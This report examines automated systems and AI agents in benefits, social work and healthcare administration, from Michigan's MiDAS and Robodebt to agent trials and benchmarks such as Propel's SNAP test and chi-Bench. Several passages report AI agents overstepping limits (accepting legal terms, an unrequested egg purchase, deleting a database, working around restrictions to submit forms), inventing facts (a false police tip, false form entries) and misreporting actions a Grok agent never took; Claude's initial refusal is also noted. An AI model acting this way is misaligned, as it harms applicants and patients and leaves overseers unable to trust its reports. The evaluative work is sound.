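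MiDAS recorded guesses as facts. It treated silence as proof of intent. It also spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over every week, including weeks in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, according to another opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If someone earned $1,300 a week for four weeks and then lost her job, her $5,200 would average $400 a week over the 13 weeks of the quarter. She would appear to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks when she had no work.

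Many people didn't know that the agency had accused them. The agency posted a questionnaire to the online account of one *Cahoo* plaintiff about ten months after her benefits ended. After she failed to answer it, the agency charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Lawson noted that the agency sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and that neither told people they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

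Even someone who did everything right could lose money for months. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 before looking at the information he had sent. In September, almost ten months after the accusation, it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and later returned his money. Part of the problem was the backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

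The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a first review, in which the agency and the US Department of Labor rechecked 22,427 findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, as Michigan Building Trades (2017) reported. (Daily Press credits this review to the state's auditor general. The auditor's own finding was that fraud held up in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).)

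The agency's final review, reported in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), was larger and covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had also referred to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%. The investigators may have received different sorts of cases, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much they helped. Lawson noted that staff could also make fraud findings, using the same rules as the software.

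In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud, so the 93% doesn't mean that 93% of these people owed nothing. MiDAS was mostly wrong about intent, which it had no way to determine, and a finding of intent could turn a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 debt. Checking only whether the person had been overpaid would have made MiDAS look much better than it was.

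The agency had little financial reason to notice the errors. Its fund for fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

Repairing the damage took far longer than causing it. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The class action that Bauserman had started in 2015 ended in a $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced in October 2022, nine years after MiDAS started looking for fraud. Because of a court ruling on deadlines, the settlement excluded everyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March 2015. Karl Williams, one of the original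 plaintiffs, lost his claim under the same ruling. He told Michigan Public that the state was still taking money from his wages in July 2017 (*“Harsh result” state says*, 2017).

Australia made the same mistake with income on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which began with a pilot in 2015, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, so students and casual workers with uneven earnings often seemed to have lied. The government then asked them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they couldn't, it billed them based on the average.

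Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging wasn't consistent with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, a decade after the pilot, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

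In both places, the agencies filled gaps in people's files with guesses, which those people then had to disprove. Officials could have asked employers for weekly figures, but that would have taken time. Leaving it to claimants took the agencies almost no effort, and it was hardest on people who had moved house, thrown away their payslips or stopped checking an old account.

### Losses that a refund doesn't repair

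Michigan and Australia could at least give back the money they had taken. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get through Medicaid. Nurses had previously used their judgement to set the hours. Now they filled in a long assessment, and the software sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours.

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas on behalf of people whose hours of care were cut, told Axios that thousands were affected. He said the state hadn't estimated how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. He eventually worked it out himself. De Liban represented one side, but the courts gave his clients much of what they wanted. In 2018 a state judge struck the system down because Arkansas hadn't given the public proper notice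 of the change. The litigation also exposed a coding error that gave some people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

Unlike the people MiDAS accused, these people knew at once that something had changed, because the carer left earlier, but they could not see the error behind it. Someone who wants to argue that she needs eight hours of care has to know why the state decided she needs five, and for a long time no one could tell her. A court order could not make up for the help with washing and eating that she had already gone without.

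England corrected its 2020 exam grades much faster, though still too slowly for some students. After the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to predict how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in earlier years and its current students' past attainment. Ofqual assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' rankings. An outstanding student at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore miss a top grade because of earlier students' results. For very small classes, where there was too little data, Ofqual relied on the teachers' estimates, which tended to be higher.

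Students got their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. After four days of protest, ministers and Ofqual abandoned the model and gave students their teacher's grade, unless the model's was higher. By then many universities had filled their places.

The 39% isn't an error rate, since teachers had graded generously. Once their grades counted, about 38% of A-level entries in England got an A or A*, up from about 25% the year before. The model worked quite well for keeping national results steady, but a model can do that and still give many students the wrong grade, and university admission depends on each student's own grade.

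England repaired its error in four days and Michigan took years, perhaps partly because everyone in England could see the problem on the same morning. Students compared their grades with their teachers' predictions and with each other, and newspapers covered the story heavily. In Michigan, each person received or missed a separate notice and had no way of knowing that thousands of others had been sent the same one. The students also had parents with votes and schools to speak for them, so visibility probably wasn't the whole explanation. Even so, errors by agents that work on one case at a time may also take a long time to correct, because the people affected can't easily see that others have the same problem.

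The fifth system is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. A company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth developed it from the records of earlier patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth. They alleged that it used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care for older people in its Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public insurance for people over 65. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family alleged that they paid for about a year of care themselves after UnitedHealth stopped paying. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it only helps to plan care.

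In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. He also excused the families from first finishing the official appeals process, which frail patients may not live long enough to complete.

The lawsuit's most quoted allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the same complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials are appealed and about 18 are reversed. The other 9,980 are never tested on appeal and could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The reversal rates in *Mathews* had the same weakness. If so few patients appeal, appeals can't be correcting many errors, however many there are.

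### What an agent adds

Much of this could happen again with agents. An agent can send a question to an account that nobody opens and treat the lack of a reply as an answer. It can spread a quarter's wages evenly over thirteen weeks, and the agency that uses it can be as slow to refund the money. Evidence from the older systems doesn't show how often current agents make such mistakes.

But the older systems guessed only where someone had programmed them to, so their errors were fairly easy to trace. Once Michigan accepted that its rules were wrong, it could look up the cases decided under them and recheck them. An agent can fill any gap with something plausible, such as a rent figure in one file and a reason for leaving a job in another. The made-up entries may have no rule in common, so an agency that discovers one has no simple way to find the rest unless it knows where every entry in every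 file came from.

Agents can also do things that nobody authorised. MiDAS could do only what its programmers had built it to do, which was to send questionnaires, notices and bills. An agent with a web browser can press most of the buttons that its user can. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card. On a benefits website, the same sort of mistake could withdraw an appeal or close a claim. In Propel's tests, agents accepted legal terms for SNAP applicants, which suggests that unauthorised commitments are already a practical problem.

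An agent can also act too fast for anyone to stop it. MiDAS was slow to correct errors, but people had 10 or 14 days to reply and another 30 to appeal before the agency started collecting. Wang and colleagues include an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. They found 60 incidents in which someone could see the problem but had no real chance to prevent it, and in 54 of them the system was working largely on its own. If an agent has already given away the only place on a programme, a right to appeal within 30 days doesn't help much.

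During a test in July 2026, an agent invented a fact and exceeded its authority. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted the form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the tip included a claim to remember seeing someone who matched a description, which the model couldn't have done.

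Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. In a separate case, the company's model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete its task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that did this in a benefits office would be failing to escalate the case.

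The false tip did no known harm, because the website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. A filter can catch an odd message with no name or contact details, but an invented rent figure on a SNAP form submitted under a real applicant's name would look like any other rent figure.

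## How well do agents handle benefits and social-work cases?

No one appears to have published a large test of AI agents on benefit applications. The closest is a small trial in Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* (27 April 2026). Propel staff asked two consumer agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in the online SNAP forms for California and Florida. There is much more evidence about whether models can answer questions about SNAP rules correctly, and several states now use AI tools on live cases, but neither shows how often an agent would fill in a form incorrectly.

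### Two agents fill in a form

The first request was "Apply for food stamps for me". ChatGPT started at once, then stopped to ask whether the user wanted to sign in. Claude refused to apply, but after the testers reworded the request slightly, it agreed to help fill in the application. Each found the right website and programme, although neither site uses the words "food stamps".

The testers then gave the agents nine facts about an invented applicant, Jane Smith: her name, address, date of birth, phone number, email address, rent, income, living situation and bank balance. She lived alone, had no income and paid $1,000 a month in rent out of $5,000 in savings, which is about as simple as a SNAP application gets. The testers told the agents to complete the form without submitting it.

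Both agents entered most of the nine facts correctly. The table shows where they differed or went wrong.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Asked the user to confirm the unit number | Couldn't work a menu on the Florida site, tried running its own code and froze the page |
| Phone number with a digit too many | Entered the first ten digits without comment | Identified the problem, then entered the first ten digits anyway |
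| Marital status | Correct | Contradicted itself |
| Social Security number | Wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later | Stated that she had applied for one but didn't have it yet |
| Box confirming that she had read the legal terms | Ticked it | Ticked it |
| Bank statement | Uploaded it without checking the balance | Couldn't upload it, but pointed out that the balance didn't match the form |

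The testers had mistyped the phone number by accident, so they ended up testing whether the agents would ask about an obvious problem, and neither did. Claude's mistake is more worrying because it had already worked out exactly what was wrong, so it needed to stop and ask, not detect errors better.

ChatGPT apparently got eight of the nine facts right, but the one it got wrong was the phone number the office would call. SNAP offices normally interview applicants, often by phone, and someone who misses the interview can have their application denied.

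The form also asked for information that the nine facts didn't cover, and the agents usually guessed. Propel considered many of the guesses statistically reasonable, but objected to any that could affect eligibility or the size of the benefit. The answers about Smith's Social Security number were worse. Nobody had told either agent whether she had one, and both wrote something false on a government form. Propel thinks they were trying to finish the job while avoiding sensitive data. Claude reported an application that Smith had never made, and a caseworker could reasonably ask her for proof of it.

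Both agents also chose paperless notices for her, ChatGPT because they were greener and Claude because it took "paperless" to mean email alerts. This choice can matter, as one of the people MiDAS accused of fraud had missed questions sent to her online account.

Neither agent completed the form within an hour without help. ChatGPT was slow and kept repeating steps after clicking in the wrong places, while Claude got stuck on the menu and the upload. Legally, a name, an address and a signature are enough to set an application's filing date and start the 30-day limit for a decision. Both agents followed the websites' advice to continue with the full form, so a real applicant could have spent that hour without filing anything.

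These errors can't be used to estimate an error rate. Propel describes the trial as exploratory and not reproducible. It tested the agents on one easy household and doesn't say how many times it ran each agent. No real applicants took part, and the agents had instructions not to submit anything, so nobody knows whether they would have sent the false statements to the state. Propel also has an interest in the result, since it makes benefits software and concluded that specialised agents could help millions of families. The results may also be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since April and no one seems to have repeated the test with them.

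### Do models know the rules?

An agent that copied every fact perfectly would still do harm if it misunderstood the rules. The most thorough test of that understanding is *Public Benefits Bench*, which measures the advice a model gives, not how it fills in forms. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, put together 459 questions of the kind SNAP recipients ask, including whether a one-off work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. The full set covers every state plus Guam and the Virgin Islands, but published scores use 230 of the questions.

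Each question has about seven criteria, checked by SNAP policy experts, that a reliable answer should meet. One language model (GPT-5.5) plays the client and answers any questions that the tested model asks. Another (Claude Opus 4.7) grades the answer. The score is the share of criteria met. These are some of the scores from 12 October 2026, for models that could search the web and ask questions:

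| Model | Criteria met | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% | $5.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% | $2.79 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% | $2.49 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in the original study, published in June, with 68.1%. The top score has risen by almost nine points in four months, but newer models haven't always done better. GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six below Opus 5. An agency that moved to the latest version of its model without retesting it could give people worse advice. Price is also a poor guide to performance, since MiMo V2.6 Pro came within about eight points of the leader at a fiftieth of the cost.

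Vals AI grades each answer against several criteria, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the answers were right. It publishes one full conversation, about how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri after someone stops qualifying. Federal rules let states remove the money either nine months after paying it or after nine months without a purchase or refund. The model explained both methods, reported that it couldn't find out which one Missouri used, and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under either. The answer still met only three of its five criteria. Another answer could meet six of seven criteria but be wrong about whether a family qualifies. Vals AI acknowledges that it doesn't yet weight questions by what is at stake.

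The grading is also imprecise. When Vals AI compared the grading model with its experts on 124 criteria, the two agreed on 80.6% of them. Where they disagreed, the model was stricter about twice as often as it was more lenient. The published scores may therefore be a few points too low, although a check on 20 answers is too small to confirm this.

The June study tested each model with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the client questions. On average, models met 28.2% of the criteria with neither, 32.7% with search alone, 52.7% with questions alone and 58.4% with both. Vals AI concludes that asking good questions matters far more than looking things up, as it does for caseworkers. That is plausible, but the test may exaggerate the difference. In the Missouri example, the simulated client's notes contained the correct answer, and the client asked several pointed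 questions that steered the model towards what the graders wanted. One was whether Missouri counts from the date of issue, which a real person who had just lost her benefits wouldn't know to ask.

Models did worst on local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. The scores for some topics are based on very few questions (only three were about denials), but the income score is more reliable because it is based on 43. The models in the June study averaged 54.8% on those questions, and SNAP eligibility depends mostly on income.

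Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports a much narrower test that better shows how this advice has changed. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. Federal rules set a limit of $3,000, or $4,500 for households with an older or disabled member. But 37 states and Washington, DC, have dropped the limit for most applicants, and Nebraska's is $25,000. GPT-3.5 replied that $10,000 might make the person ineligible, which is wrong in most of the country. The best 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, replied that it depended on the state and named the 13 states that still had limits.

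The older answer could lead an eligible person to give up before applying, and no agency would record that as a wrongful denial. The improvement is real, but it was on one question, which Propel had picked because it was hard. Models still averaged only 66.1% on the nine questions about savings and other assets in Vals AI's June study.

### Knowing what to ask

An agent that helps people find benefits has to identify what information it still needs from them. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* with 82 New York City programmes, from tax credits to air-conditioner subsidies. Each agent was given the eligibility rules and questioned a simulated household until the agent was ready to decide which programmes the household qualified for.

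The agents' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's "eligible" answers that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the programmes people qualify for that the agent finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning before each step, averaged 35.7, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing.

The agents often asked only about the person they were talking to and not about the rest of the household. When they read the rules for a child-care programme, they asked how old the child was without first checking whether there was one. They also often said they were ready before they had the facts they needed.

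The researchers' own agent, ProADA, has a language model turn each programme's rules into a short computer program before the conversation starts. The agent first runs this program with no facts about the household. Whenever the program needs a missing fact, it halts, the agent asks the person for that fact, and the program runs again, until it reaches an answer. With GPT-4o, ProADA raised the average F1 to 55.6 while asking almost the same number of questions.

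On households resembling the city's real population, ProADA was 86.8% accurate, but an agent that always answered "not eligible" would have been 84.5% accurate, because only 15.5% of the cases were eligible. Unlike such an agent, ProADA found two-thirds of the benefits these households qualified for. On a second, harder set, chosen to cover unusual combinations of circumstances, it found only 39%. One of the researchers, playing the agent on 39 cases from the harder set, decided 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 63.3% for ProADA on the whole set.

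GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it makes guessing harder. Both agents in Propel's trial guessed when a question went unanswered, but in ProADA a missing fact stops the program. However, ProADA couldn't handle a person who replied "I don't know", which plenty of real applicants would have to say about a former partner's income or a landlord's tax details. An agent for benefits work would need to hand such cases to a caseworker.

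### What happens on live cases

Propel has also tried using AI to help real SNAP recipients. About 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users miss an expected deposit each month, often because of a problem with a form or document. Many apply again, which starts a new 30-day wait, when sending in one late form might have been enough. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two attempts.

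In California, about 1,300 people used an online questionnaire that suggested why their money hadn't arrived and what to do about it. A language model wrote the code, but people edited it before launch, and the finished tool followed fixed steps. The other test, in spring 2025, gave about 1,000 people across the country an AI chat assistant that passed cases it couldn't handle to Propel's staff. It recognised "smrf" as Hawaii's six-month report form and switched to Haitian Creole when a user did. Neither tool was an agent, since users still had to fix the problem with the state themselves.

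Just over half of the people offered the chat assistant used it. People in both tests got their benefits back somewhat faster, and more often within the same month, than people in a randomly assigned control group. Propel calls the gains "modest but meaningful" but gives no figures, so they are hard to judge. If the control group also had about 1,000 people, a difference of four percentage points in the share who got their benefits back could easily be chance. Propel also doesn't report how often the assistant gave wrong advice. Propel's *Using AI tools to help SNAP recipients navigate simplified reporting* describes a later test of what Propel calls an AI agent, meant to help people work out which changes in their lives they must report.

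State governments have mostly bought tools that check cases for mistakes before benefits are paid. Michigan uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that MiCARA had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months.

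He also said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, though accounts differ on how many cases that covers. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the sum to about 1,500 reviews, or about $100 each, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or less than $9 each. Neither account gives the number of potential errors that caseworkers confirmed, or the number of families who were getting too little.

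Blake reports that the state hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. That rate matters a great deal when most cases are correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 cases contain a mistake, and that a tool catches 80 of them but also flags a tenth of the 900 correct ones. More than half of its 170 flags (90) would then be wrong. If staff really do make every decision, a wrong flag doesn't end anyone's benefits by itself, but it may lead a caseworker to ask an eligible family for another document.

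In a letter of 30 July 2026, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked for the missing evidence: test results, examples of false or made-up output, and the numbers of reviewed cases that ended in approval, denial or a changed amount. They also asked how accurate the tool is for people with limited English or incomplete paperwork, and whether caseworkers can see its reasoning or only its conclusion. Caseworkers can check the tool's work better if they can see its reasoning. One who sees that the tool has read a fortnightly pay stub as weekly can correct the mistake in seconds, while one who sees only a warning has to search the whole file.

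Official statistics can't yet show whether MiCARA works. Michigan's payment error rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, but the department seems to have introduced the tool later. The rate also excludes wrongful denials, so even a sharp fall next year wouldn't show whether those had changed.

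Other states have published even less. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that scores cases by how likely they are to contain a mistake. SAS reports that in the first two months caseworkers used it to identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments. West Virginia bought the same system for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning, which seven of the state's members of Congress called "relatively unproven". New York City uses AI to spot mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case, according to ArcaMax. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims, Axios reports. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), broadcast on 30 November, described the states' new SNAP systems as "untested".

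None of these deployments has published a rate of wrongful denials. Nevada comes closest. Blake reports that the state says its system hasn't caused any erroneous denials or delays, but it gives no count to support this. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should watch for sharp drops in eligibility. That would probably catch a disaster on the scale of MiDAS, but it would miss a tool that wrongly turned away one more family in every hundred.

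SNAP already measures wrongful denials separately from payment errors, so a state could compare the cases its tool flagged with similar cases it didn't flag, without needing a new kind of survey.

### Case notes in social work

Social workers probably use language models most often to write records. Many British councils now give them tools that record a visit, transcribe it and draft the case note. These tools don't take actions, so they aren't agents. But a note can stay on a family's file for years, and it influences later decisions about care or a child's safety.

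For a study published in February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked at how social workers in 17 English and Scottish councils use these tools. Many valued the time they saved and said they could pay more attention to clients. Some also described serious mistakes. In one case, an AI summary included suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. Social workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to an hour checking a note. Because the study relied on interviews, it can't show how common such errors are.

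An error can also make a situation look safer than it is. In 2024 the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, reported on a child protection worker who had apparently used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The child's father had allegedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the worker's report described it as an age-appropriate toy and a sign that the parents were supporting the child's development. The commissioner found that this played down the risk to the child, although it didn't change the outcome of the case. ChatGPT was then an ordinary chatbot, and that version is old by current standards, but an agent that filed its own reports could make the same mistake without anyone reading the text first.

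Even a careful reader would miss some distortions in AI-written summaries. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (2025) took real care records of 617 older people from a London council, changed only the person's sex, and had language models summarise both versions. Of two models from 2024, Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems and disabilities more prominently than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound more capable could receive less help. Her social worker would have trouble noticing the bias, because every sentence in the summary could be true and there would be no male version to compare it with.

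## How well do agents do clinical and insurance work in simulations?

Researchers have tested healthcare agents much more than benefits agents, mostly in simulations. They copy the software that clinics and insurers use and fill it with invented or anonymised patients, so an agent's mistakes can't hurt anyone. In 2026, AI systems diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than doctors did. But when agents had to persuade an insurer to approve a treatment, or place the right orders in a patient's record, the best ones typically completed between a quarter and a half of their tasks.

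### An imitation clinic and insurer

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026), also written CHI-Bench, is probably the hardest test of insurance work. It simulates 20 healthcare apps and sets 75 tasks, 25 in each of three jobs. In prior authorization, the agent works for a clinic and asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In insurer review, it works for the insurer and decides whether to approve a treatment. In care management, it phones a patient with a condition such as diabetes or depression and invites her to join a support programme. If she agrees, it assesses her and writes a care plan. A language model plays the patient.

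The agent can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the researchers developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. It covers office procedures, medical guidelines and insurers' policies. Some tasks require the agent to play several roles in turn, such as the insurer's nurse and then its doctor. The agent can't go back after a handoff, so if the nurse's review leaves out a criterion, the doctor's review starts from an incomplete file.

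An attempt has to pass two checks. A program inspects the simulated records, including the final status of the case, the forms and letters, and any changes the agent made to another patient's file. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then grades the written reasoning against a list of requirements. An attempt that misses any requirement fails.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a language model paired with software that lets it use tools. Every configuration tried every task three times. These were the four best:

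| Configuration (May 2026) | One attempt (pass@1) | All three attempts (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code | 26.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 20.9% | 9.3% |

With only 75 tasks, the top score could be off by almost nine points in either direction, so the order of these four is uncertain. Their strengths also differed a lot. GPT-5.5 had the best score in prior authorization (29.3%) and one of the worst in care management (1.3%).

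To imitate an office worker's usual queue of cases, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 all 25 cases from one job in a single session. Across the three jobs, their average score fell from about 23% to 3.8%. (The paper compares the 3.8% with the 28.0% in the table, but Opus 4.6 didn't take part in this test.) In the sessions that the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once and left most of them unfinished. Lack of memory doesn't seem to explain the drop, because Opus 4.7 finished about as few cases as GPT-5.5, even though only GPT-5.5 ran out of room for its working text. An insurer could avoid much of this problem by starting a new session for each case.

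Another test used GPT-5.5 agents for both the clinic and the insurer in prior authorization cases. They passed none of 23 cases, compared with 30.4% when GPT-5.5 worked only for the clinic. A pass required both sides to get everything right, so even if each had succeeded independently at its usual rate, only about two cases would have passed. More worryingly, in 18 cases the insurer's side never finished the doctor's decision, so a real patient would still have been waiting for an answer.

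The first eight authors work at Actava AI, which has a commercial interest in this field. In its press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), the company says the agents failed "real clinical cases", but a language model generated all the patients. Actava has published its code and tasks, so others can check the results.

### A shoulder operation that no one requested

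Chen and colleagues describe several of the failures in detail. In one, a 54-year-old man needs surgery to repair a torn rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder, because other treatments haven't worked. An agent running Grok 4.3 has to get his insurer's approval.

The agent opened a case, gathered the medical evidence and wrote a letter explaining why the man needed the operation. It then saved the insurer's request form blank. When it assembled the documents, the software reported that the request wasn't ready to submit and listed 16 missing required fields. The agent already had the answers, including the man's insurance details and the codes for his diagnosis and operation. But it only recommended next steps and stopped, so the insurer never received the request.

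Grok 4.3 was one of the weakest models in the test, but none of the 30 configurations ever completed this task. In a real clinic, the outcome would depend on whether someone read the agent's last message. A clerk who did could finish the form fairly quickly.

A failure on the insurer's side would have been harder to catch. Another agent running Grok 4.3 had to process a request for cataract surgery. It wrote that it had sent the case to a nurse and obtained a doctor's sign-off, but it hadn't used any tools, so it had done neither. A clerk who read that message would have had no reason to check further.

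Such inventions were the main cause of only 0.8% of the 5,886 failed attempts, which the researchers classified partly with a language model. In 35.4%, the agent had the relevant facts but made a wrong medical or procedural judgement. In 23.3%, it left out a required step. It got stuck, ran out of time or refused to act in 15.6%, and misread a policy in 13.2%. Nearly all the rest involved faulty commands to the software.

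Agents also opened, on average, only 29.3% of the policies that a task called for. That figure is probably too low for prior authorization, where the researchers' method often failed to identify which policy an agent had used. In care management, where the method worked better, agents opened 82.3% of the relevant policies in successful attempts and 62.9% in failed ones.

GPT-5.5's score in insurer review fell from 32.0% to 17.3% when the researchers removed the part of the handbook on how to do the job. But more guidance didn't always help. In prior authorization, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with neither the job instructions nor the medical library than with just one of them. With one, it tended to check everything exhaustively and then refuse to submit the request if it was unsure, whereas with neither it simply submitted the request, and the scoring accepted it. An agent can therefore score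 better by checking less, even though that is a bad habit in a clinic.

### When the right move is to ask

The agents did worst on cases where something was missing. The table shows how often attempts passed, averaged over all 30 configurations. The insurer figures are calculated from the paper's breakdown by review stage.

| Correct outcome | Tasks | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic submits a complete request | 8 | 37.8% |
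| Clinic finds or obtains a missing document | 12 | 1.6% |
| Clinic asks the doctor for more evidence before submitting | 5 | 2.2% |
| Insurer approves | 9 | 31% |
| Insurer refuses | 10 | 17% |
| Insurer pauses the case and asks for more information | 5 | 3% |

(The remaining insurer task, where the right answer was that no review was needed, had no passes at all.)

Unreasonable scoring could explain part of the gap. Nine of the prior authorization tasks were never passed by any agent, perhaps because they were very hard or because the scoring required something arbitrary. But a healthcare worker who hadn't helped to build the test tried three of the clinic tasks with missing material and completed all three, so at least some of those tasks were fair.

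A failed attempt doesn't show what the agent did instead. It may have submitted an incomplete request, or it may have found the gap and then got stuck. If an insurer's agent failed a case it should have refused, it didn't necessarily approve that case.

*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes a case from another test, an order for a feeding pump. The patient's file contains the required record of a face-to-face evaluation, but it is more than six months old, which makes the order invalid. The agent should stop and record why. Many agents could read the date but carried on, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork to the supplier. Claude did much the same in Propel's trial when it noticed the extra digit in a phone number and then filled in the form without asking.

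This is probably the most important weakness in these results for vulnerable patients, because people with complicated illnesses, several doctors or a recent change of address are more likely to have gaps in their files. An agent that works well only with complete files would serve these patients worst.

### Most of the steps, few of the tasks

The feeding pump example comes from *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026). The test has agents click through websites as a clerk would, using an imitation patient record, two insurers' portals and a fax system. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization, disputes over refused claims, and orders for medical equipment. *HealthAdminBench* divides these into 1,698 subtasks, such as copying a diagnosis code or attaching a document, and scores both the subtasks and the full tasks.

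GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the subtasks right but completed only 26.7% of the tasks, which have about 12.6 subtasks each on average. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 36.3%. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 82.8% chance of getting each subtask right, it would complete about 9% of tasks of that length. Its actual completion rate was much higher, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks, as they were in the software chains that Wan and colleagues tested.

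The researchers read through Opus 4.6's attempts and found that it often forgot details from earlier in the task, even though it had a place to write notes. It also avoided downloading and uploading files, which many of these tasks need. It seldom went back to the patient's record when an insurer's form required something it hadn't collected.

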